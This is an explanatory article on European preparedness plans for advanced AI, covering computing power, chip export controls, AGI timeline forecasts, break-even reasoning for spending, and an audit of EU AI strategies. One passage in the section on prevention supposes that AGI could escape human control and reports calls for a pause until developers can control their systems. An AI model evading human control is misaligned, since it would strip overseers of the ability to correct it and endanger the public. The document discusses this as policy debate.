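# National and regional preparedness plans for advanced AI, and access to computing power

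## What a preparedness plan is and why computing power matters to it

A preparedness plan for advanced AI sets out what a government will do, who will do it and how it will be funded if AI systems come to match people at most cognitive work. Governments keep comparable plans for pandemics, floods and gas supply interruptions, which settle in advance who decides, what has to be in stock and when each measure starts. The idea is recent for AI. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute RAND, and the Centre for Future Generations, a nonprofit think tank, published a detailed European case for it in December 2025. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) urged the President of the European Commission to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report". Much of its argument, and of the debate since, concerns computing power: who owns the chips, who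 may buy them, and who can cut off access to a finished model.

### The terms

Negele and colleagues use a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Software that could take over an insurer's claims handling, accounts, legal letters and programming, and do them as well as its current staff, would be a strong candidate. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins would not qualify, even if it did so better than any biologist.

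Experts disagree about what "AGI" means. OpenAI defines it as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical labour. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts whom 30 governments and several international bodies nominated, limits its definition to cognitive tasks. Negele and colleagues sort definitions by milestone: AI that matches people at AI research, at scientific desk work in general, at all cognitive work, or at all work, including physical work. They think AI might pass these milestones in roughly that order, because it learns fastest where success is easy to check. A government that ties emergency measures to "AGI" without naming the milestone could still be arguing about whether the term applies after AI has begun to automate its own development.

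Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it refers to change. GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020, struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. Five years later, frontier models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), a July summary of the views of more than 100 experts, frontier AI has gone in about three years from struggling with basic tasks to nearing the limits of what current tests can measure. These are the experts' views, not the Commission's official position, but they suggest that the list of weaknesses in the RAND Europe study is out of date. That list describes the systems of 2025 and includes a model's failure to run a small vending business reliably.

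Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers count it in floating point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Training a frontier model takes roughly 10^25 to 10^26 of them (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros). An AI gigafactory, a type of large computing site that the EU plans to support, would hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips.

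Developers train a model by feeding it data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, on a cluster of chips that may run for months. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as summarising a contract for a civil servant. A developer pays for training before earning anything from the model, whereas the cost of inference grows with every use.

An export control is a rule that forbids sending goods, software or technology abroad, or to foreign persons, without a licence. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of the most advanced chip-printing machines to China. Controls can also apply outside the country that imposes them. Under the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, a chip made in Asia with specified American technology can need an American licence.

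### A strategy, a law and a plan

An industrial AI strategy, which is easily mistaken for a preparedness plan, sets out how a country's firms and public services are to adopt AI and profit from it. The newest European example is the blueprint that Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy, handed to President Ursula von der Leyen on 30 November 2026. *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (IO+, 2026) reports that it contains ten initiatives across fields such as healthcare, farming, transport and robotics, each with a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. One aim is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent; Negele and colleagues put the current share at about 5 per cent. The Commission brought the blueprint forward from March 2027 because AI was moving so fast. The blueprint is still only advice, and the Commission will study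 the recommendations and take stock in March 2027, according to *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (Adevărul, 2026).

An AI law imposes duties on those who develop, sell or use AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, sets conditions for high-risk ones and adds obligations for the makers of general-purpose models. "General-purpose" is a far lower bar than AGI, since a model can qualify without being able to do anyone's job. The Act gives the Commission power to demand information from developers, which is useful to planners, but it does not cover what a finance ministry should do if income tax receipts fall because software has replaced salaried staff.

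How much of a preparedness plan is used depends on how AI develops. If progress stalled next year, the industrial strategy would still make sense and the law would still apply, but most of the plan's emergency measures would go unused. If AGI arrived in three years, firms would be adopting AI quite different from the kind the strategy was designed for, and officials would use the preparedness plan.

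The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* began with more than forty possible measures. Evaluators judged each for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and for how it would fare in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement. They kept twenty. The six most urgent include faster permits for data centres, pay close to industry levels for AI experts in government, and a unified European capital market. The capital market has been on the EU's economic agenda for years, and a sceptic may fairly ask why it should now be called AI preparedness. The scores are judgements, and other evaluators might have kept a different twenty. Still, measures that would help in every future are a sensible core for a plan, because nobody knows which future will come.

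An industrial strategy does not cover how to act under pressure. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of scenario games about AI crises, included 17 sessions held in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Players had to draft immediate and longer-term responses, and the researchers then collected the capabilities and "playbooks", or agreed sequences of action, that players thought Europe would need. Capabilities, such as a team able to test a dangerous model, take time to build. A playbook is easier to produce, but it is much less useful if officials start writing it during the crisis.

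Some existing publications come closer to preparedness, but Negele and colleagues explain why none of them would be enough. The EU's Strategic Foresight Report looks 10 to 20 years ahead across many subjects and seldom specifies who should act. The International AI Safety Report gives a technical consensus on capabilities and risks but does not advise any particular country. The Strategic Compass, the EU's defence strategy, does not treat AGI as a separate challenge. An AGI Preparedness Report would be narrower than the Foresight Report and more political than the Safety Report, and it would cover the economy and society as well as defence.

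Independent experts have since written something close to a full draft of a preparedness plan. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) pairs recommendations for senior policymakers with implementation details for their staff. Its contributors wrote it in a personal capacity between May and September 2026. No government or company commissioned it, and it binds no one. It does not cover military AI or how best to support AI adoption, which is the main subject of the Snabe blueprint.

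### The RAND Europe study

The study diagnoses a problem and calls for action, but it contains no plan of its own. The reason it gives is that mistakes at this scale would be expensive. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres might look essential today but turn out to be wasteful if the technology changes course.

They conducted a narrative literature review, reading about 300 items between July and November 2025, including journal articles, preprints, government reports and industry analyses. They searched by keyword and through the bibliographies of earlier work until new sources added little. They favoured credible work from the past five years that addressed their questions directly and relied on analysis more than speculation. This kind of review suits a young and scattered field, where the task is to lay out the arguments and assess which hold up. It is less suited to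 measurement, because the authors choose and weigh sources by judgement, and another team might choose differently. The core review also covers only works in English published by November 2025, and the language restriction is a real limit for a study of 27 member states that also considers China.

From this reading the authors concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe should prepare for the possibility. They then set three questions for the AGI Preparedness Report to answer:

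1. How can Europe capture economic benefits from AGI while remaining sovereign?
2. How can Europe prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change?
3. How can Europe strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity?

Most of the dispute about computing power concerns AI sovereignty, which here means a state's ability to use, choose and control the AI it depends on without another state's permission. Negele and colleagues suggest that military, intelligence and critical infrastructure systems probably need full European control, that less sensitive uses could depend on a foreign supplier if continuity is credibly assured, and that ordinary purchasing might be enough for the rest. They would have the commissioned report first decide which uses belong in each group. A government cannot work out how many chips it needs until it has made this decision, because the number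 depends on what the chips are for.

The second question covers jobs and tax revenue, AI-enabled attacks, and the speed of government. One of its harder parts is deciding whether faster decision procedures should start when models can work alone on month-long tasks or only when unemployment changes. The third question concerns Europe's part in international rules, including whether it could supply technical tools that the United States and China might use to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

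The paper applies three tests to judge how ready Europe is. The first is strategic awareness, a government's ability to follow what frontier AI can do and what this means for its own interests, from the labour market to bioweapons. A government that fails this test will misjudge when to act and may buy the wrong things. The second is competitive position and leverage, which covers what Europe has (models, compute, data, capital, energy, talent, and firms able to put AI to use) and what others need from it, such as chipmaking machines or access to its market. A well-informed government that fails this test knows what is coming but has no means to respond. The third is robustness of policy, which is whether existing strategies have clear goals, enough money, coordination between the EU and national governments, and room to change course.

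The study finds that Europe falls short on all three tests. The tests have no scores or pass marks, so this verdict rests on comparison, mostly with the United States, China and the United Kingdom. It is therefore more reliable for things that can be counted, such as chips or investment, than for the coherence of a strategy. The study also notes that how well governments carry out their strategies may matter as much as what the strategies contain, but it mostly examines their contents.

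### Why compute enters the plan

Progress in AI has come from data, algorithms and computing power. All three matter to planners, but computing power is the easiest for one state to keep from another. Published training methods are available to anyone, and data can be copied. Computing power depends on advanced chips, which are physical goods made in a handful of factories, so customs officers can stop shipments of them.

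Negele and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A country that never trains a frontier model still needs compute, because every use of a model consumes some. Newer models increase this demand because they give better answers, up to a point, when they get more computing time per question. Software agents that work through long tasks also occupy chips for longer than a single reply does. Developers also use models to generate training data for other models, so a shortage of chips also reduces the supply of data.

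Very few firms can make AI hardware. According to the study, the American company NVIDIA dominates the design of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and South Korea leads in the fast memory used with them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. The laser in one such machine has 457,329 parts. Building a rival to any of these firms would take many years. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to develop extreme-ultraviolet machines and failed.

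Concentration among firms gives power to the states that license them. The United States has the most leverage because most advanced chips and the tools for making them, including ASML's machines, contain or depend on American technology. The Netherlands has leverage through ASML. Most other European states have no comparable veto and would be affected if another country used its own.

How much compute a state needs depends on how close to the frontier of AI development it has to stay. The study cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach the same performance every eight months. A modest stock of chips might therefore soon be enough for a fixed task, such as reliable transcription in a hospital. Better algorithms help less at the frontier, because the developers with the largest clusters adopt them too and use the compute they save to build stronger models.

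### Three kinds of access

"Access to compute" covers several things that can fail separately. The first is access to data centres, the buildings that supply chips with power, cooling and network connections. A state can host them or rent capacity abroad. Renting is quick, but in a shortage the foreign owner decides which customers come first. Renting abroad is also unsuitable for some uses. Robots on a production line need faster responses than a data centre on another continent can provide, and an intelligence service will want a facility cut off from outside networks.

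Even a finished building with a grid connection can't compute anything without chips, and the obstacle to getting them may be a licence rather than money. Under a Biden administration rule that the US has since revoked, 18 EU member states, most of them NATO allies, faced limits on how many advanced chips they could import.

Owning chips does not guarantee access to finished models. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet, so a developer, or a government with authority over it, can end the service from abroad. *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to restrict non-US users' access to its most advanced models. A group of AI researchers had just published a fictional scenario in which such an order came in 2029.

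An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot be cut off remotely, but the user needs chips and a data centre to run it. Independence from model suppliers therefore requires spending on hardware. Open-weight models may also be less capable, and the experts whom the European Commission consulted called models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute for frontier models. A state that wants frontier models can seek guarantees from foreign suppliers or build its own. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* covers both routes but gives more attention to guarantees, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive.

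## Deciding whether to plan for AGI

Before a government pays for chips, supplier guarantees or its own models, it has to decide whether AGI is likely enough to plan for. To decide, it needs a rough probability rather than an exact date, and some idea of why experts disagree and what each measure would cost if AGI never came.

### How the RAND Europe study reached 2030 to 2040

Negele and colleagues give 2030 to 2040, or earlier, as a plausible window for AGI, but they do not claim that it is likely by any particular year. They reached this window by reviewing other people's forecasts and then looking for obstacles that might stop progress short of AGI.

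Most of the forecasts came from two reviews. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, written by Benjamin Todd for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares five groups. The heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within about two to five years. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 25 per cent chance by the early 2030s and a 50 per cent chance by the 2040s. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put AGI about 50 years away in 2020, but by late 2024 they gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2031. Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave it roughly a 25 per cent chance by the late 2020s. The latest dates came from 33 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting political events. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, their median forecast was a 25 per cent chance by 2048.

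The research institute Epoch AI wrote the other review in 2023. It covers "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and separates forecasts that use an explicit model from those that rest on judgement. Epoch's weighted average of the model-based forecasts put the chance of transformative AI at 8 per cent by 2030 and 27 per cent by 2050. The corresponding figures for the judgement-based forecasts were 25 and 57 per cent. Epoch's staff chose the weights.

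Negele and colleagues then looked for obstacles to progress in data, computing power and algorithms. By late 2024 developers had used most of the good text on the internet, but they partly made up for the shortage by also training models on problems whose answers software can check. What models learn this way may not carry over to other work. For example, an assistant trained on American tax returns could struggle with European ones. Electricity is another limit, since AI data centres might need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total power capacity. Even so, leading experts expected training runs about 1,000 times larger than the largest of 2025 before the decade ends. Progress in algorithms is the hardest to predict, because researchers may run out of good ideas or AI may start to supply them. The study found no single bottleneck that would make further rapid progress implausible.

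The 2030–2040 window is a judgement, not a calculation from these findings. Someone who trusted only Epoch's models, whose median falls in the 2080s, would have chosen a much later window. The search for obstacles only gives a government reason not to rule out early AGI, which is all that Negele and colleagues claim.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters on when most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 per cent.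 Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that headlines about "AGI in 2050" tend to omit. The overall chances of AGI by those dates are therefore lower. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

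The same experts may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They also predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. However, software is only a small part of the institute's definition of AGI, and progress may be slower in other areas.

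The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the length of tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Another was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one.

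The median forecast of mid-2028 is bold. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability took a person about an hour and a half. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes just over ten doublings, which at four months each would last until the autumn of 2029. For the forecast to be right, the doubling would have to speed up further, or developers' unreleased models would have to be well ahead of the ones METR has measured.

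AI Futures has since moved its dates earlier again. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but says he disagrees with the group on the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027, which he puts somewhat below 50 per cent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, but he too now expects it sooner, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April he listed what was missing: models that keep learning from experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning.

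The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 states that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate sharply, and it gives no date for AGI. A finance ministry can't base a budget on so wide a range, but the range fairly describes the disagreement.

### How much the definitions explain

These forecasters are not all predicting the same event. Sentinel, a forecasting team, asked its members about artificial superintelligence, a much higher bar than AGI. The 103 AI researchers whom the website Cybernews polled in October 2026 also had different events in mind. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of them think AGI already exists, while 52.4 per cent think it still needs a fundamental breakthrough. A small online poll is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, but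 it shows how widely answers to the same question can differ.

| Source | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Negele and colleagues | AI matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030–2040, or earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
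| Kokotajlo and colleagues | An AGI company would sooner lose all its software engineers than its AI coders | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3 per cent: already; 24.3 per cent: within two years |
| Sentinel | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median 2039, if no slowdown or catastrophe intervenes |

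Differences in wording account for some of the spread. Kokotajlo's date and the panel's could both be right if an automated coder arrives decades before AI that outperforms good lawyers, auditors and teachers at nearly everything they do on a computer. Small changes in wording matter too. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the bar as "top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile in the main text. As 80,000 Hours points out, Metaculus's definition requires skill with robots but not the ability to pursue long projects, so AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

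Differences in definition do not fully explain why forecasts differ. Sentinel's forecast is for an event that is harder to achieve than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet its median date is eleven years earlier. Part of this gap may come from Sentinel's assumption that nobody slows AI down. The rest is probably real disagreement about the pace of progress, which clearer definitions will not resolve.

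### Is AGI too vague or too hyped?

Some critics think governments should not plan around AGI, because the idea comes from company marketing. Their best-known target is a remark in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). Von der Leyen recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but said the Commission now expected this in 2026.

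More than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The National (2025) reported that their letter accused her of relying on technology companies' marketing and of coming close to feeding a speculative bubble. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), put the number of signatories at more than 200 by November. They also described the possible consequences of hype. The EU, for example, wants to triple its data centre capacity, while data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Their warning about data centres is fair, but an industrial strategy that never mentioned AGI could create the same demand for electricity.

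The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. The speech partly supports this. Von der Leyen was asking for a more flexible budget, since the EU allocates 90 per cent of the current one in advance, and she used AI, along with floods and heatwaves, as an example of change that nobody can foresee seven years ahead. Her argument holds whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2046. Still, the scientists were right to object to her prediction, because she gave a date without evidence and "approach human reasoning" is too vague for anyone to check whether the prediction came true.

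Company leaders have obvious reasons to exaggerate, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. But their recent forecasts have been more accurate than critics suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower and company leaders slightly faster. What the leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Fairly accurate forecasts over 18 months also don't show that company leaders will be right about AGI.

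Vagueness is easier to deal with than hype, because a plan can avoid the term "AGI". *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* uses "transformative AI" instead, but that term is also vague on its own. A plan would do better to name events that officials can observe. Kokotajlo's milestone is crude, but a ministry could check whether a large developer still employs software engineers.

### Will adoption be slow anyway?

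In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may improve quickly but expect its economic effects to take decades. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners had reorganised production around it. They argue that hospitals, courts and firms will likewise adopt AI only as fast as they can change procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, also emphasises adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread a new general-purpose technology across their economies, whether or not they had led in inventing it.

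A government persuaded by this would focus on adoption, as in the Snabe blueprint. In September 2026, von der Leyen similarly said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026).

Expert opinion gives the slow view considerable support, but not enough to justify planning for it alone. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts how important AI would be by 2040. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance that it would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, the highest figure for any single answer. They gave another 35 per cent in total to larger effects, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. Economists are at least as divided. Negele and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects AI to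 add only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, and others who expect growth of well over 10 per cent a year.

The comparison with electricity is also weaker for AGI than for today's AI. Software that matched people at most cognitive work could rewrite a firm's programs, draft its new procedures and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Adoption would speed up but still take time, because the software could not make a parliament pass a law or a regulator trust it any sooner.

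Some dangers do not depend on a country adopting AI. A criminal group with a capable model can attack hospitals in a country where few firms use AI. And the more successfully a country adopts AI, the more it stands to lose if its supplier cuts it off. Von der Leyen made this point in November 2026, warning that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). A government that takes Ding's advice therefore needs a preparedness plan more than a government that ignores it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept a good part of such a plan, since they recommend that governments invest in resilience.

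### Would a plan feed a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has argued that claims of a race to AGI between the United States and China go beyond the evidence. He interpreted Chinese policy in 2025 as concentrating more on applying AI than on reaching AGI first. He fears that such claims will create a race. If he is right, a European plan that presents AGI as the key to military dominance would slightly increase that risk.

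How much alarming language in a European plan could worsen a race to AGI depends on what kind of contest it is. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces the subject with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other. Betrayal is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would do better by staying silent. If AGI is a contest of this kind, the powers will race whatever Europe publishes. But perhaps each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. In that case, the outcome depends on what they believe about each other, and alarming language can do real harm by weakening that trust.

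In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) describes how the harm might arise. Leaders who present commercial AI as a threat to national survival are arguing for emergency measures outside the normal rules, and they succeed if firms and the public accept that description. Export controls and investment restrictions then bring strategic rivalry into previously ordinary trade.

Europe has limited power to intensify an AI race, because it has a small share of the world's computing capacity and the US and Chinese governments already treat AI as a strategic priority. Most of a preparedness plan is also not competitive. Training Belgian officials to respond to an AI-enabled cyberattack, for example, will not lead either government to speed up its AI programme. The objection that planning fuels a race applies much more strongly to building a European frontier model or using ASML's machines as leverage in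 negotiations, and Negele and colleagues want their proposed report to examine both. Planners can assess these projects separately from emergency planning and ask whether each would still be worth doing if there were no race.

### Prevention instead of preparation

People who think AGI could escape human control may see preparing for it as preparing for a disaster that governments should prevent. thezvi writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if developers build it in 2027. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wants a pause until developers are much better at controlling and securing their systems. If they are right, retraining programmes for office workers would not address the main danger. A plan might even do harm by leading the public to believe that AGI is inevitable.

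Support for slowing AI development now extends well beyond campaigners. Nearly four in ten researchers in the Cybernews poll favoured it. In September 2026 von der Leyen called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced that she would bring the leading American AI developers together to discuss the risks. A day later, the title of Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) raised doubt about whether the EU could curtail AI. The developers that would have to slow down are mostly American or Chinese, and US officials argue that a slowdown would help China. The EU can set conditions for selling AI in Europe, but it cannot order companies in California to stop developing it.

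Prevention could therefore fail despite Europe's best efforts, and a government that had worked on nothing else would then face AGI unprepared. Prevention and preparation also need many of the same people. An agreement to limit AI development is worth little unless governments can judge what a model can do and check what is happening inside data centres, and a good preparedness plan would pay for that expertise. Money and ministers' attention are limited, so the two aims will still compete to some extent. A plan can reduce this competition by treating a negotiated slowdown as a goal to work towards. The Centre for Future Generations does something close to this. It tested its measures in five possible futures, including one of international cooperation, called "Diplomacy".

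### Does early preparation keep its value?

Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast timelines builds capacity that remains valuable even if progress slows, while preparing for slow ones leaves Europe dangerously exposed. Their warning about wasteful data centres fits less well with this argument, and they also ask how Europe can avoid spending too much too early.

The claim holds for measures that have other uses. Officials who can test AI models will help to enforce the AI Act even if AGI never arrives, and a practised response to AI-enabled cyberattacks will work against ordinary ones. The claim fails for purchases that become outdated, such as AI chips bought for an emergency in 2029, which will be poor value by 2036. The twenty measures that the Centre for Future Generations selected are limited evidence for the claim, because its evaluators were looking for measures that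 do well in every future. Their list shows that some measures do, but not that preparation in general does.

Early warnings can also damage a government's credibility. Ministers who announce that AGI is coming in 2028 will find it harder to be taken seriously in 2033 if nothing has happened. This could easily happen, because even careful forecasters change their minds. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasts, notes that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. A plan tied to their median would have changed its deadline twice in little more than a year. thezvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the decisive events come later.

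### A break-even test

A short calculation shows how likely AGI has to be before a measure is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives while the measure is still useful, *C* the measure's net cost, and *L* the loss it would avoid if AGI came. The net cost is what remains after subtracting any benefits that the measure brings with or without AGI. On average the measure saves *p* × *L*, so it pays if

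*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that spending €1bn on expert staff, crisis exercises and backup contracts would avoid €50bn of losses if AGI arrived. The spending would be worthwhile if the probability of AGI were above 2 per cent, which is €1bn divided by €50bn. If spending €100bn on data centres would avoid €500bn of losses, the threshold would be 20 per cent. This threshold is ten times as high because the data centres cost a hundred times as much but avoid only ten times the loss.

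The cheap package is worth its cost on almost any forecast. Even Epoch's average of the cautious models gives a probability of 8 per cent by 2030, four times the threshold. Whether the data centres are worth building depends on which forecasts the government believes. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a probability of about 20 per cent by 2039, which is the break-even point, but most chips bought in 2027 would be obsolete by then. Only the more aggressive forecasts put the probability above 20 per cent within the chips' useful life.

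The thresholds also depend on the assumptions. If ordinary customers would pay €60bn to use the data centres, the net cost falls to €40bn and the threshold falls to 8 per cent. If the data centres have only a 50 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, the expected saving halves and the original threshold doubles to 40 per cent.

The formula is easy to abuse, because a large enough assumed loss can justify almost any measure. Raising the avoided loss to €5,000bn, for example, would make the data centres break even at a probability of 2 per cent. A planner should therefore ask exactly how a measure would avoid the loss, and treat the size of the disaster as a separate question. The formula also counts a euro lost in a national crisis the same as a euro in a normal budget, but a cautious government might reasonably pay somewhat more than break-even to avoid ruin.

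Cheap measures that a government can reverse need much weaker evidence than expensive ones that it cannot, and governments can often turn the second kind into the first. The government could spend €2bn on sites, permits and grid connections and decide about the other €98bn later, instead of committing €100bn at once. If AGI came, spending the other €98bn would avoid €500bn of losses, a gain of €402bn. The first €2bn would therefore be worth spending even if the probability of AGI were only about 0.5 per cent. This assumes that the warning comes early enough to finish the buildings, and that someone is still willing to sell Europe the chips.

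## Taking stock of the EU's strategies

A government that decides to plan for AGI usually has some relevant work to build on. By the end of 2025 the EU had two AI strategies, an investment initiative and an AI law, and in 2026 it received two sets of outside advice. A preparedness plan can reuse some of this work, but its drafters need to find out which parts are usable and which tasks nobody has taken on.

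### Four audit questions

A drafter can turn the test of robustness that Negele and colleagues apply to Europe's policies into four questions to ask of any document:

1. Does it state a goal for AGI?
2. Does its money match its goal?
3. Who coordinates it?
4. Can the government change it quickly?

A strategy can mention AGI without setting a goal for it. A goal describes a result and a date, so that an outsider can check whether it was met. "Europe will lead the world in AI" is too vague to check. "By 2028 every public hospital can work for a month without its foreign AI supplier" would count as a goal, although it doesn't mention AGI.

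Headline sums can combine grants, loans, guarantees and private investment that the government only hopes to attract. An auditor needs to separate these and check whether the money is new or comes from an existing programme, and when it will be available. Whether it is enough depends on the goal. A billion euros would retrain many hospital staff but cover only a small part of a frontier AI programme.

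To assess coordination, the auditor should look for a named person or office that can settle a dispute between, for example, an energy regulator and a defence ministry, because a forum can help them understand each other but can't make either give way.

A strategy's legal form largely determines how quickly a government can change it. The Commission can revise a communication, its name for a policy paper, by publishing another one, but amending an EU law takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the national governments. Funding is also slow to redirect, because the EU allocates most of its budget years in advance.

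A strategy can do badly on these questions and still serve its purpose well. For example, a programme that helps bakeries forecast demand does not need a position on AGI. The drafter should therefore compare the answers across all the documents and look for tasks that none of them covers.

### The Action Plan and Apply AI

The first of the EU's two strategies, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025), commits the EU to becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". This goal is vague, because a "leader" could be ahead in research, factory robots or revenue. In a passage quoted by Negele and colleagues, the plan also describes how the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI that matches human capabilities, but this is an expectation rather than a goal.

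Progress is easier to see in things the Commission can count. One year after the launch, The Brussels Times reported that the EU had 19 AI factories, which give researchers and start-ups time on European supercomputers, and 13 "antennas" that extend this access to more regions. The Commission had also launched a data strategy, opened an office to help technology workers move between India and the EU, and was still preparing an AI skills academy. For a preparedness plan, the number of AI factories matters less than who may use them in an emergency. Someone would have to decide beforehand, for example, whether a hospital that had lost its AI supplier could take computing time from a university running a climate model.

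The second strategy followed in October 2025. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task that humans can, and says that advances in memory, reasoning and autonomous behaviour are leading towards it. This definition is stricter than the working definition Negele and colleagues use. Software that did nine-tenths of all office work would not meet it, even though governments would already be losing income tax revenue as a result of that software.

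The Commission follows this definition with a Frontier AI Initiative to develop European models. Its response to the prospect of AGI is thus to help European developers build more advanced AI, which gives a labour ministry no guidance on what to do if a developer elsewhere builds AGI first. In another part of the strategy, which comes closer to preparedness, the Commission promises to monitor AI's effects on jobs, watch for disruption and offer training to workers at risk of losing their jobs. But it sets no level of job losses at which monitoring should lead to action.

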